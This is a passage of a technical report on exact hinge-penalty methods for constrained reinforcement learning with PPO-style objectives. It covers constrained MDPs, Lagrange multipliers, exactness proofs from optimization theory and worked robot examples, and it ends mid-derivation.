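# Exact penalty methods for constrained policy optimization with PPO-style objectives

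## The constrained problem and PPO's clipped objective

Constrained policy optimization is reinforcement learning under limits. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which gives each action a probability in each state, to increase the expected reward. Many tasks also produce something that has to stay low, such as collisions or energy use. Exact penalty methods replace the limit on that quantity with a penalty in the training objective, so an ordinary optimizer can work on the problem without handling the limit separately. They are called exact because, at some finite penalty size, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one.

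*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. The resulting method is called P3O. Other algorithms share that abbreviation, but in this report it always means Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a reward at each step. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

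$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t C_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit, which people choose. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100.

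In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks, robots cross a cluttered space and incur a cost, separate from the task reward, when they run into the clutter. For a simpler, invented example, suppose a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard. It makes only one choice, at a fork where every run begins. The fast lane leads through hazards and brings a total discounted reward of 180 at a total discounted cost of 20. The detour brings a total discounted reward of 100 at no cost. If the robot takes the fast lane with probability $p$, then $J_R = 100 + 80p$ and $J_C = 20p$. Under a cost limit of $d = 10$, the best policy has $p = 1/2$ and an expected reward of 140.

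That policy satisfies the constraint even though half of its runs cost 20, twice the limit, because $J_C$ is an average over runs. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, but the methods discussed here use the average. The definition also doesn't specify whether the constraint must hold during training. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) distinguish safe exploration, where every policy during training must respect the limit, from safe convergence, where only the final one must. Safe convergence may be enough for a robot that learns in a simulator, but it isn't enough for one that learns on a factory floor.

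### From the global problem to an update problem

When the policy is a neural network, we can't search over all policies at once, so training is iterative. Each iteration runs the current policy $\pi_k$ to gather data, then uses the data to pick a somewhat better policy. The advantage function lets us judge a new policy using data from the old one. The reward advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, minus the expected total reward from following $\pi$ from $s$. The cost advantage is defined the same way, with cost in place of reward.

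Suppose the robot currently takes the fast lane with probability 0.4, so its expected reward is 132 and its expected cost is 8. The fast lane has a reward advantage of 180 − 132 = +48 and a cost advantage of 20 − 8 = +12. The detour has a reward advantage of −32 and a cost advantage of −8. The reward advantages average to zero when weighted by the current probabilities, and so do the cost advantages, as advantages always do.

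The performance difference lemma connects these local figures to the overall totals. The change in expected return from an old policy to a new one equals the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states and actions that the new policy produces, and scaled up by $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state. These shares sum to one, so the factor in front converts the average back into a total. Later papers credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. For each step in a run of the new policy, they take the reward plus $\gamma$ times the old policy's value of the next state, minus its value of the present state. In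 the discounted sum of these terms, all the values cancel except the first, which leaves the return of the run minus the old policy's expected return from the starting state. Each term averages to an advantage, so averaging over runs gives the formula. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) interprets the lemma as a form of credit assignment, since it splits the difference between two policies into differences between single actions.

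At the fork the arithmetic is easy to check. Moving from 0.4 to 0.5 gives an average reward advantage of 0.5 × 48 − 0.5 × 32 = 8, which is the gain from 132 to 140. The average cost advantage is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, and 8 + 2 = 10. (The fork takes up a share $1-\gamma$ of discounted time, so the factor in the lemma cancels.)

Applied once to reward and once to cost, the lemma turns the global problem into the update problem:

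$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d .$$

The current policy's reward is a constant, so it drops out of the objective. The constraint limits the new policy's average cost advantage per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a current cost of 8 and a cost limit of 10, this average can be at most 0.02. If the current cost were 12, the average could be at most −0.02.

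The update problem so far involves no approximation. When it has a solution, that solution always meets the limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each solution also improves the reward, but this requires a current policy that already meets the limit, because a policy that exceeds the limit may have to give up reward to get back under it.

The difficulty is $\rho_\pi$. It describes where the new policy would go, and the data come from the old one. In practice algorithms average over the old policy's states instead, a substitution that is correct to first order for small changes of policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bounded the error. Their algorithm, CPO, solves the update problem with the old states and allows the policy to move by at most $\delta$ in KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The new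 policy's cost then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The denominator makes this a weak promise. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the extra term is about $1400\,\epsilon_C$. If a step costs at most 1, no policy's total can pass 100, so the bound is empty once $\epsilon_C$ reaches about 0.07. The cost in the paper's own experiments did stay near the limit, which suggests that the worst case is rare there. Ray and colleagues later found that CPO did poorly on the Safety Gym tasks next to methods with adaptive penalties. What carries over to every method of this family is the condition behind the bound: the data are only informative about policies close to the one that gathered them.

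### The probability ratio and the clipped surrogate

PPO keeps the new policy close by changing the objective. The first ingredient is the probability ratio, the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's:

$$r(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)},$$

with $\theta$ for the network's parameters. If the robot's probability of taking the fast lane goes from 0.4 to 0.5, that action's ratio is 1.25. Multiplying each sampled advantage by its ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions. It does nothing about the states.

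Maximizing the average of $r(\theta)A$ without any restraint tends to push the ratios far from 1, where the estimate is no longer any good. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore proposed the clipped surrogate

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r(\theta)A,\;\text{clip}(r(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ by the nearest edge. With a clip width $\epsilon$ of 0.2 the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The two actions at the fork show what the minimum does:

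| Sampled action | Reward advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Value in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | +48 | 1.25 | 60 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Fast lane | +48 | 0.75 | 36 | 38.4 | 36 |
| Detour | −32 | 0.75 | −24 | −25.6 | −25.6 |
| Detour | −32 | 1.25 | −40 | −38.4 | −40 |

The fast lane is the better action for reward, so the objective grows as the probability of taking it rises, up to a ratio of 1.2, and then stays at 57.6. The detour is the worse action, so the objective grows as the probability of taking it falls, down to a ratio of 0.8. In the other two rows the policy has moved in the wrong direction. The objective is not clipped there, so its gradient still moves the policy back. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it is never higher than the unclipped estimate.

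Clipping restricts updates less strictly than CPO's limit on step size. It removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the band, so it only approximates a trust region, a hard boundary around the old policy, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Because all sampled actions share one set of network parameters, an update driven by other samples can still push a ratio outside the band.

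Clipping works well enough in practice. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scored them on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while clipping at 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, negative only because of one task, the running "half cheetah". Replacing clipping with a fixed penalty on the KL divergence gave averages between 0.62 and 0.72 for coefficients from 0.3 to 10, and an adaptive coefficient reached 0.74 at best. This penalty limits changes in the policy rather than cost, but the same choice between a fixed and an adaptive coefficient comes up below.

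Clipping alone does not enforce a cost limit. If PPO trains the robot on reward alone, the first update raises the probability of the fast lane from 0.4 to about 0.52, where the clipped objective gives no remaining incentive to raise it further. The expected cost is then 10.4, already above the limit. The next update centers the clipping range on the new policy, so the probability can rise again. After enough updates, the robot always takes the fast lane, at a cost of 20.

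### The price of the limit

The Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, $\lambda^*$, is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the cost limit is raised. In the robot's case, the best achievable reward is $100 + 4d$ for any limit $d$ up to 20. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 raises the best reward from 140 to 144, so $\lambda^*$ is 4 units of reward per unit of allowed cost. A limit above 20 would never bind, and $\lambda^*$ would be zero.

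The simplest way to penalize cost is to give it a fixed weight $w$ and maximize $J_R - wJ_C$. OpenAI's illustration is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is still worth the fine. The problem is worse in the fork example, where no weight singles out the policy with $p = 1/2$. The best policy always takes the fast lane when $w < 4$ and never takes it when $w > 4$, and all policies tie when $w = 4$.

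Most tasks have more than two routes, so some weights can produce behavior between the extremes, but Achiam and colleagues still saw a similar jump. In their Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1, the policies had very high costs, and with a weight of 5, they never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues add that designers cannot work out before training which weight gives the safety level they want, and that even a weight that is right at the end of training does not protect against unsafe behavior during it.

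An adaptive multiplier searches for the price during training. In the version that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison, each iteration applies the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

so the weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a speed set by the step size $\alpha$. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a multiplier of this kind. The designer picks the acceptable cost and leaves the fine to the algorithm. The weakness is delay, since the multiplier only responds to violations that have already happened.

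The hinge penalty keeps a fixed coefficient $\kappa$ but charges only for the excess:

$$J_R(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The penalty is zero for a robot with an expected cost of 9 and $10\kappa$ for one with an expected cost of 20. The Ant-Circle result is therefore not direct evidence against the hinge penalty, because the weight in that test applied to every unit of cost, including those below the limit. P3O adds a clipped version of the hinge to PPO's loss, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite $\kappa$ is enough to make the penalty exact for the update problem.

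They also report stable results over a wide range of $\kappa$. In *CSPO*, however, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue that penalty methods need careful tuning and often large coefficients, and that a badly chosen coefficient makes the policy either too cautious or persistently in violation of the constraint. They also criticize adaptive multipliers for oscillating around the limit. This raises the questions of how large $\kappa$ has to be, what training produces if it is too small, and whether a coefficient fixed in advance does any better than a multiplier adjusted during training.

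## Why a hinge penalty with a finite coefficient can be exact

A hinge penalty increases at its full rate as soon as the constraint is violated. If that rate exceeds the objective's initial improvement per unit of violation, a small violation makes the penalized objective worse. In a convex problem, a large violation does too, so the penalized problem has the same best solution as the constrained one. Mathematicians proved this in the 1960s for optimization problems in general. This section minimizes a loss, as most of their papers do. For a constrained Markov decision process, the loss is $f=-J_R$ and the constraint function is $g=J_C-d$, so $g\le 0$ means that the policy meets its cost limit.

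### One problem under two penalties

Suppose we want to minimize $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le 1$. The constraint moves the minimizer from $x=2$ to $x=1$, where the loss is 1. If we loosen the limit to $1+z$, the lowest loss becomes $(1-z)^2$, which falls at a rate of 2 per unit of $z$ at first and then more slowly. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ equals that initial rate, so it is 2.

The hinge version drops the constraint and minimizes

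$$(x-2)^2+\kappa\max(0,\,x-1).$$

To the right of 1 the derivative is $2(x-2)+\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the derivative reaches zero at $x=2-\kappa/2$, which is over the limit. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the derivative is positive everywhere to the right of 1, and the minimizer is exactly 1.

A quadratic penalty, $\kappa\max(0,x-1)^2$, behaves differently. Its minimizer is $1+1/(1+\kappa)$, which approaches 1 but never gets there.

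| $\kappa$ | Minimizer with the hinge | Minimizer with the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.667 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.091 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.010 |

The two penalties behave differently because their slopes differ at the boundary. At $x=1$, the loss falls at a rate of 2 as $x$ increases. The hinge penalty rises at rate $\kappa$ as soon as $x$ exceeds 1, so a $\kappa$ of 2 or more offsets the decrease in loss. The quadratic penalty rises at rate $2\kappa(x-1)$, which is zero at the boundary. For any finite $\kappa$, a small enough step over the limit therefore lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

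Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, state the requirement for a class of penalties. The penalty must be zero when there is no violation and positive otherwise, and its slope at zero violation must be positive and finite. The squared violation fails the last condition because its slope at zero is zero, but the sum of the violation and its square meets it because the linear term has a positive slope there.

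The usual way to reduce the constraint violation left by a quadratic penalty is to solve a sequence of problems with increasing $\kappa$. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, explains why this becomes difficult. The curvature of the penalized loss grows with $\kappa$ in some directions and stays the same in others, and many optimizers work poorly on such a loss. In the example, reducing the excess to 0.01 requires $\kappa=99$. The second derivative is then 200 to the right of the limit and 2 to the left, and gradient descent with a step size above 0.01 overshoots by more than the error it is correcting.

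The hinge also has an economic interpretation. *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) points out that minimizing a hinge-penalized loss is equivalent to keeping the constraint but letting the optimizer buy extra allowance at a price of $\kappa$ per unit. In the example, once the optimizer has bought $z$, a little more allowance is worth $2(1-z)$ per unit. At a price of 1, it buys until $z=0.5$, which gives the 1.5 in the table. At a price of 2 or more, it buys nothing. Linear programming has long used this device as the big-M method, where M is a price "sufficiently large" to drive the purchases to zero, and Mangasarian's thresholds specify how large that is.

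### The proof for convex problems

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Assume that $f$ and $g$ are convex, that the set of allowed $x$ is convex too, and that $x^*$ solves the constrained problem. Assume also the Slater condition, which says that some $x$ has $g(x)<0$. The claim is that for every $\kappa>\lambda^*$ the penalized loss

$$P_\kappa(x)=f(x)+\kappa\max(0,\,g(x))$$

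has exactly the same minimizers as the constrained problem.

Most of the work lies in showing that a finite price $\lambda^*$ exists. Let $v(z)$ be the lowest loss we can reach when the constraint is $g(x)\le z$. Convexity enters here: because $f$ and $g$ are convex, so is $v$, which means that each further unit of allowance is worth no more than the one before it. The Slater condition enters next. It lets us tighten the limit slightly and still have a solvable problem, so $v$ is finite on both sides of $z=0$. A convex function that is finite on both sides of a point has a line that touches it there, has a finite slope and never goes above it. Extra allowance can't hurt, so the slope is zero or negative. Call it $-\lambda^*$:

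$$v(z)\;\ge\; f(x^*)-\lambda^* z .$$

Any $x$ has a loss of at least $v(g(x))$, by the definition of $v$. Setting $z=g(x)$ gives

$$f(x)+\lambda^* g(x)\;\ge\; f(x^*)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

At $x^*$, this inequality reduces to $\lambda^*g(x^*) \ge 0$. Since $\lambda^* \ge 0$ and $g(x^*) \le 0$, the product is also at most zero, so it must be zero. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier $\lambda^*$ is zero.

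With these facts the exactness proof takes one line. Take any $x$ that violates the constraint, so $g(x)>0$. Then

$$P_\kappa(x)=f(x)+\kappa g(x)\;>\;f(x)+\lambda^*g(x)\;\ge\;f(x^*)+\lambda^*g(x^*)=f(x^*)=P_\kappa(x^*).$$

- The strict inequality holds because $\kappa>\lambda^*$ and $g(x)>0$.
- The weak inequality holds because $x^*$ minimizes $f+\lambda^*g$, which took convexity and the Slater condition.
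- The equality after it is complementary slackness.
- The last equality holds because $x^*$ meets the limit and pays no penalty.

Every violating point is therefore strictly worse than $x^*$. At points that meet the limit, the penalty is zero and $P_\kappa$ equals $f$, so the two problems have the same minimizers. Milosevic and colleagues give this chain, written for maximization, in an appendix. In the running example with $\kappa=3$ and $x=1.5$, the chain is $1.75>1.25\ge 1$.

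The proof uses the Lagrangian $f+\lambda^*g$, whose second term is positive when cost is above the limit and negative when it is below. Minimizing the Lagrangian directly also works in the example, but only if the weight is exactly 2. A weight of 3 moves the minimizer to 0.5, well inside the limit, while a hinge with $\kappa=3$ leaves it at 1. The hinge still works when its coefficient is too high because the penalty is zero at the limit and everywhere below it, so reducing cost further doesn't lower the penalty.

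The same holds for the robot at the fork, whose best policy takes the fast lane with probability $p=1/2$. No fixed weight on cost makes this policy the unique optimum, but a hinge with any $\kappa > 4$ does, because the penalized reward then falls as $p$ rises above $1/2$, changing at a rate of $80-20\kappa$.

As in the fork, the expected reward and cost in any CMDP with finitely many states and actions are linear in the shares of discounted time that the policy spends on each state and action. Milosevic and colleagues note that this linearity is the classical basis for solving such problems by linear programming. Linear functions are convex, so the theorem covers the whole constrained problem when we write it in terms of those shares.

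### When there is no room to spare

The result can fail without the Slater condition. Suppose we want to minimize $x$ subject to $x^2\le 0$. Both functions are convex, and the only feasible point is 0. The hinge penalty gives $x+\kappa x^2$, whose minimizer, $-1/(2\kappa)$, is nonzero for every finite $\kappa$. The constraint function has zero slope at the solution, so the hinge acts as a quadratic penalty. Han and Mangasarian describe a two-variable problem with the same defect, in which the only feasible point is not a local minimum of the penalized loss.

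Mangasarian shows that only the nonlinear constraints need to be strictly satisfiable, and that the linear ones just have to be satisfiable together with them. If we write the same restriction as $x\le 0$ and $-x\le 0$, any coefficient above 1 is exact. This matters for a cost limit of zero, because no policy can get strictly below it when costs can't be negative. At the fork, the hinge still works for $d=0$, because any $\kappa$ above 4 makes the robot always take the detour.

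### Who proved it, and with which threshold

Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, thinks exact penalties probably originated in the big-M method, though he isn't certain that it motivated them. The earliest nonlinear result he found is from Eremin (1966), who showed that for convex problems the optimum minimizes the penalized loss once the coefficient exceeds a threshold set by the multipliers.

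Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (1967) appeared at almost the same time. Its main appeal was computational, since in the convex case a single unconstrained problem, or at most a finite sequence of them, replaces the constrained one. Zangwill computed his threshold from a strictly feasible point instead of from the multipliers. Burke considers this the deeper result because it doesn't assume that multipliers exist and can even be used to prove that they do. Mangasarian later showed that Zangwill's threshold is always larger than the one based on multipliers, so it gives a larger penalty coefficient than necessary.

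In 1975, Bertsekas allowed a different penalty function for each constraint. According to Burke, he compared each function's slope at zero violation with the multiplier of its constraint. The penalized problem keeps the constrained problem's optimum when every slope is at least as large as the corresponding multiplier, and the two problems have exactly the same solutions when every slope is strictly larger.

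### A coefficient equal to the multiplier

If $\kappa$ is equal to $\lambda^*$ rather than strictly larger, the penalized loss can have minimizers that violate the constraint. For example, minimizing $-x$ subject to $x\le 0$ gives the solution $x=0$, with $\lambda^*=1$. With $\kappa=1$, the penalized loss is $-x+x=0$ for every $x\ge 0$, so the constrained optimum is still a minimizer, but so are infeasible points such as $x=5$ and $x=1000$.

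Mangasarian's argument uses the strict inequality $\kappa>\lambda^*$ to show that any minimizer of the penalized loss is feasible. Suppose $\tilde x$ minimizes the penalized loss at coefficient $\kappa$, and let $h\ge 0$ be its constraint violation. Since $x^*$ is feasible, its penalized loss is $f(x^*)$, so $f(\tilde x)+\kappa h\le f(x^*)$. At coefficient $\lambda^*$, $x^*$ minimizes the penalized loss, so $f(x^*)\le f(\tilde x)+\lambda^*h$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(\kappa-\lambda^*)\,h\le 0$. If $\kappa>\lambda^*$, then $h$ must be zero. If $\kappa=\lambda^*$, the inequality reduces to $0\le 0$ and doesn't restrict $h$.

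Ties don't occur in the problem with $(x-2)^2$, where a coefficient of exactly 2 gives the single minimizer 1 because the loss is curved. But ties are normal in linear problems, and a finite CMDP is linear in the sense described above. At the fork with $\kappa=4$, the penalized reward is $100+80p-4(20p-10)=140$ for every $p$ from 1/2 to 1. So a robot that always takes the fast lane, at twice the permitted cost, scores as well as the best policy that respects the limit.

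In Burke's theorem for convex problems, the weak inequality preserves the optimum, and the strict one makes the solution sets equal. Milosevic and colleagues prove their exactness result for $\kappa>\lambda^*$, but the theorem in their main text claims equal solution sets for $\kappa\ge|\lambda|$. Their proof doesn't cover this claim, and the examples above show that it doesn't hold in general. The error does little harm in practice, because nobody sets the coefficient exactly equal to the multiplier. Near the multiplier, however, the penalized reward is almost flat. At the fork with $\kappa=4.1$, always taking the fast lane scores 139, while the best policy scores 140, and noise in the estimates could easily hide the difference.

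### Several constraints

With several constraints, the natural penalty is a sum of hinges with a common coefficient, $\kappa\sum_i\max(0,g_i(x))$, and $\kappa$ has to exceed the largest of the constraints' multipliers $\lambda_i^*$.

To see why that is enough, write $g_i^+$ for $\max(0,g_i)$. If $\kappa$ is larger than every multiplier and $x$ violates at least one constraint, then

$$\kappa\sum_i g_i^+(x)\;>\;\sum_i\lambda_i^*g_i^+(x)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i^*g_i(x),$$

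and the rest of the proof goes through as before. The sum of the multipliers never comes into it, because the optimizer pays separately for each violation.

Extending the example to two constraints shows why a smaller coefficient fails. Suppose we minimize $(x-2)^2+(y-3)^2$ subject to $x\le 1$ and $y\le 1$, which gives multipliers of 2 and 4. With $\kappa=3$, the hinge penalty keeps $x$ at 1, but $y$ settles at 1.5 because raising $y$ above 1 initially reduces the objective by 4 per unit and adds only 3 per unit in penalty. Here $\kappa$ equals the average of the two multipliers, so matching the average is not enough to enforce both constraints.

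The threshold depends on the form of the penalty. If we penalize only the largest violation, moving $x$ and $y$ over their limits together adds $\kappa$ per unit to the penalty and raises the objective by $2+4=6$, so $\kappa$ must be at least the sum of the multipliers. Han and Mangasarian give a general rule: if the penalty measures the violations with some norm, the threshold is the dual norm of the multiplier vector. This covers both cases because the sum and maximum norms are dual to each other.

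The penalty coefficient a constraint needs also depends on its units. If we measure the constrained quantity in grams instead of kilograms, its violations become 1000 times larger and its multiplier 1000 times smaller. A common coefficient has to exceed the largest multiplier, so it may be far larger than the other constraints need. With separate coefficients, each one only has to exceed its own constraint's multiplier.

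### What remains without convexity

A neural network's expected reward and cost are not convex functions of its parameters, so the theorem above doesn't apply to them directly. Pietrzykowski proved the first local version, which doesn't require convexity, in 1969. It concerns a strict local solution, meaning a point that is better than all other nearby points that satisfy the constraints. If the gradients of the active constraints, those that hold with equality at the solution, are linearly independent, then the solution is also a local minimum of the penalized loss for every sufficiently large coefficient.

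Han and Mangasarian weakened the condition. When all constraints are inequalities, it's enough that some direction lowers every active constraint at once, to first order. This is a local analogue of the Slater condition. For a single cost limit, it means that the gradient of the cost isn't zero at the solution, so some small change of the parameters would reduce the cost. Under a further condition on the curvature, they also recover the familiar threshold, showing that the solution is a strict local minimum of the penalized loss when the coefficient exceeds the largest multiplier. Conditions of this kind are called constraint qualifications. *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions* (Bertsekas and Koksal, 2000) shows that each of the main ones, including Slater's, implies a property it calls pseudonormality, which guarantees a finite local coefficient.

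Burke shows that a finite coefficient makes the solution a local minimum of the penalized loss if and only if the problem is calm there. Calmness means that shifting the limit by a small amount lowers the loss near the solution by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The multiple and the coefficient are the same number. The problem with $x^2\le 0$ isn't calm. Loosening its limit to 0.01 lowers the best loss by 0.1, or 10 per unit of loosening, and loosening it to 0.0001 lowers the best loss by 0.01, or 100 per unit. The reduction per unit grows without bound as the loosening shrinks, so no finite coefficient is large enough.

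A hinge penalty that is locally exact may not be globally exact. Without convexity, later units of constraint violation can reduce the loss by more than the first. For example, let $x$ range from 0 to 10, and minimize $-x^2$ subject to $x\le 1$. The multiplier at the solution is 2, so with $\kappa=5$ the point $x=1$ is a local minimum, with a penalized loss of −1. But at $x=10$ the penalized loss is $-100+45=-55$. The hinge is exact over the whole range only when $\kappa$ exceeds 11. If $x$ had no upper bound, no finite coefficient would make it exact. Discounted returns are bounded when the reward per step is, so a policy can't keep improving its return indefinitely, but with a coefficient just above the local multiplier, a policy far over the limit may still score much better than the local solution.

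The optimizer can also get stuck at a point that violates the constraint. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* calls such a point an infeasible stationary point: the total violation is nonzero, but no small move reduces it to first order. Suppose we minimize $(x-2)^2$ again, now subject to $x^3-3x+3\le 0$. Only values of $x$ below about −2.1 satisfy this constraint, but the constraint function also has a local minimum at $x=1$, where its value is 1. Gradient descent with small steps from $x=2$ ends up near 1.03 if $\kappa=10$ and near 1.003 if $\kappa=100$, so a higher coefficient only moves the result closer to that local minimum. For a robot, the equivalent would be a policy that breaks the limit and for which every small change increases the violation, although a quite different policy would be safe. Exactness theorems describe where the minima are, but they don't guarantee that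 training finds the right one.

### What the kink costs a gradient method

The steep initial slope that makes the hinge penalty exact also puts a kink in the loss, usually at the solution. In the first example with $\kappa=4$, the gradient is −2 just left of 1 and +2 just right of it. Because the gradient doesn't shrink near the solution, as it would for a smooth loss, the steps don't shrink either. With a fixed step size of 0.1, gradient descent ends up oscillating between about 0.89 and 1.11. The quadratic penalty with the same coefficient and step size settles at once, but at the wrong value, 1.2. Smaller steps narrow the hinge's oscillation but don't reduce the quadratic penalty's error.

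A larger coefficient makes the oscillation worse, even though the minimizer doesn't change. With $\kappa=100$ and the same step size, each crossing of the limit sends $x$ back to about −8.7, and $x$ takes eleven steps to cross the limit again. Any coefficient above 2 makes the penalty exact in theory, but an optimizer with a fixed step size behaves very differently at 100 than at 4.

Burke wrote in 1991 that exact penalties of this kind were controversial as computational tools because of the kink. The main complaint was the Maratos effect, in which the kink prevents the rapid final convergence that the better algorithms of the time could otherwise achieve. Researchers responded by correcting the steps and by developing smooth penalty functions that are still exact. PPO would not converge that fast anyway, because it takes many small gradient steps on noisy estimates. The sudden change of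 gradient at the limit matters more for PPO, and it grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

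## How large the coefficient must be, and what a smaller one does

A hinge penalty is exact when its coefficient $\kappa$ exceeds the multiplier $\lambda^*$. To use this rule for a constrained Markov decision process, we need to know that a finite multiplier exists and roughly how large it is before training starts.

### Why a CMDP has a finite multiplier

A policy's expected reward isn't a concave function of its action probabilities. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and its run ends if it turns right. Always turning left earns 1 and always turning right earns 0. If we average the action probabilities of these two policies, the robot turns left half the time at each junction, and its expected reward is only 1/4.

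Averaging how often the robot takes each turn works better. The policy that always turns right never reaches the second junction, so the averaged frequencies describe a robot that reaches it in half of its runs and always turns left there. That robot earns 1/2, the average of the two rewards.

Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. For a finite CMDP, the whole problem is then a linear program:

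$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)C(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The flow equations on the second line require the time spent in each state to match the rate at which the robot starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the policy. A linear program with a solution always has finite multipliers, so a finite CMDP has them whenever some policy satisfies the limit, even if no policy satisfies it strictly.

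*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and costs and the Slater condition. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the largest value of $J_R(\pi)-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)$ over all policies is at least the highest $J_R$ of any policy that satisfies the constraint. The duality gap is the smallest difference between these two values over all $\lambda\ge 0$.

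To show that the gap is zero, they take two different cost limits and the best policy for each. Some policy has frequencies halfway between those of the two, or at any other mixture. Its reward and cost are mixtures in the same proportion, so it meets the mixed limit and earns the mixed reward. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. The exactness proof for convex problems used convexity only to establish this property, so the proof carries over to policies. In particular, every policy satisfies

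$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\;\le\;J_R(\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy that meets the limit. The rest of this section relies on this inequality.

A zero duality gap concerns only the optimal value, so a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian can still exceed the cost limit. As the fork example showed, when the weight on cost equals the multiplier, policies over the limit can tie with the best permitted one. Knowing the multipliers is therefore not enough to make constrained learning as easy as ordinary learning, though *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) remarks that the zero gap makes it seem so.

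The zero-gap result also assumes a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies robust problems, in which a policy must handle a range of possible environments. It gives an example where the gap is positive when the lower and upper bounds on a probability differ, and zero when they are equal.

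### Bounding the multiplier with one safe policy

Suppose we know a policy $\bar\pi$ that is strictly below the cost limit. Putting it into the inequality above and rearranging gives

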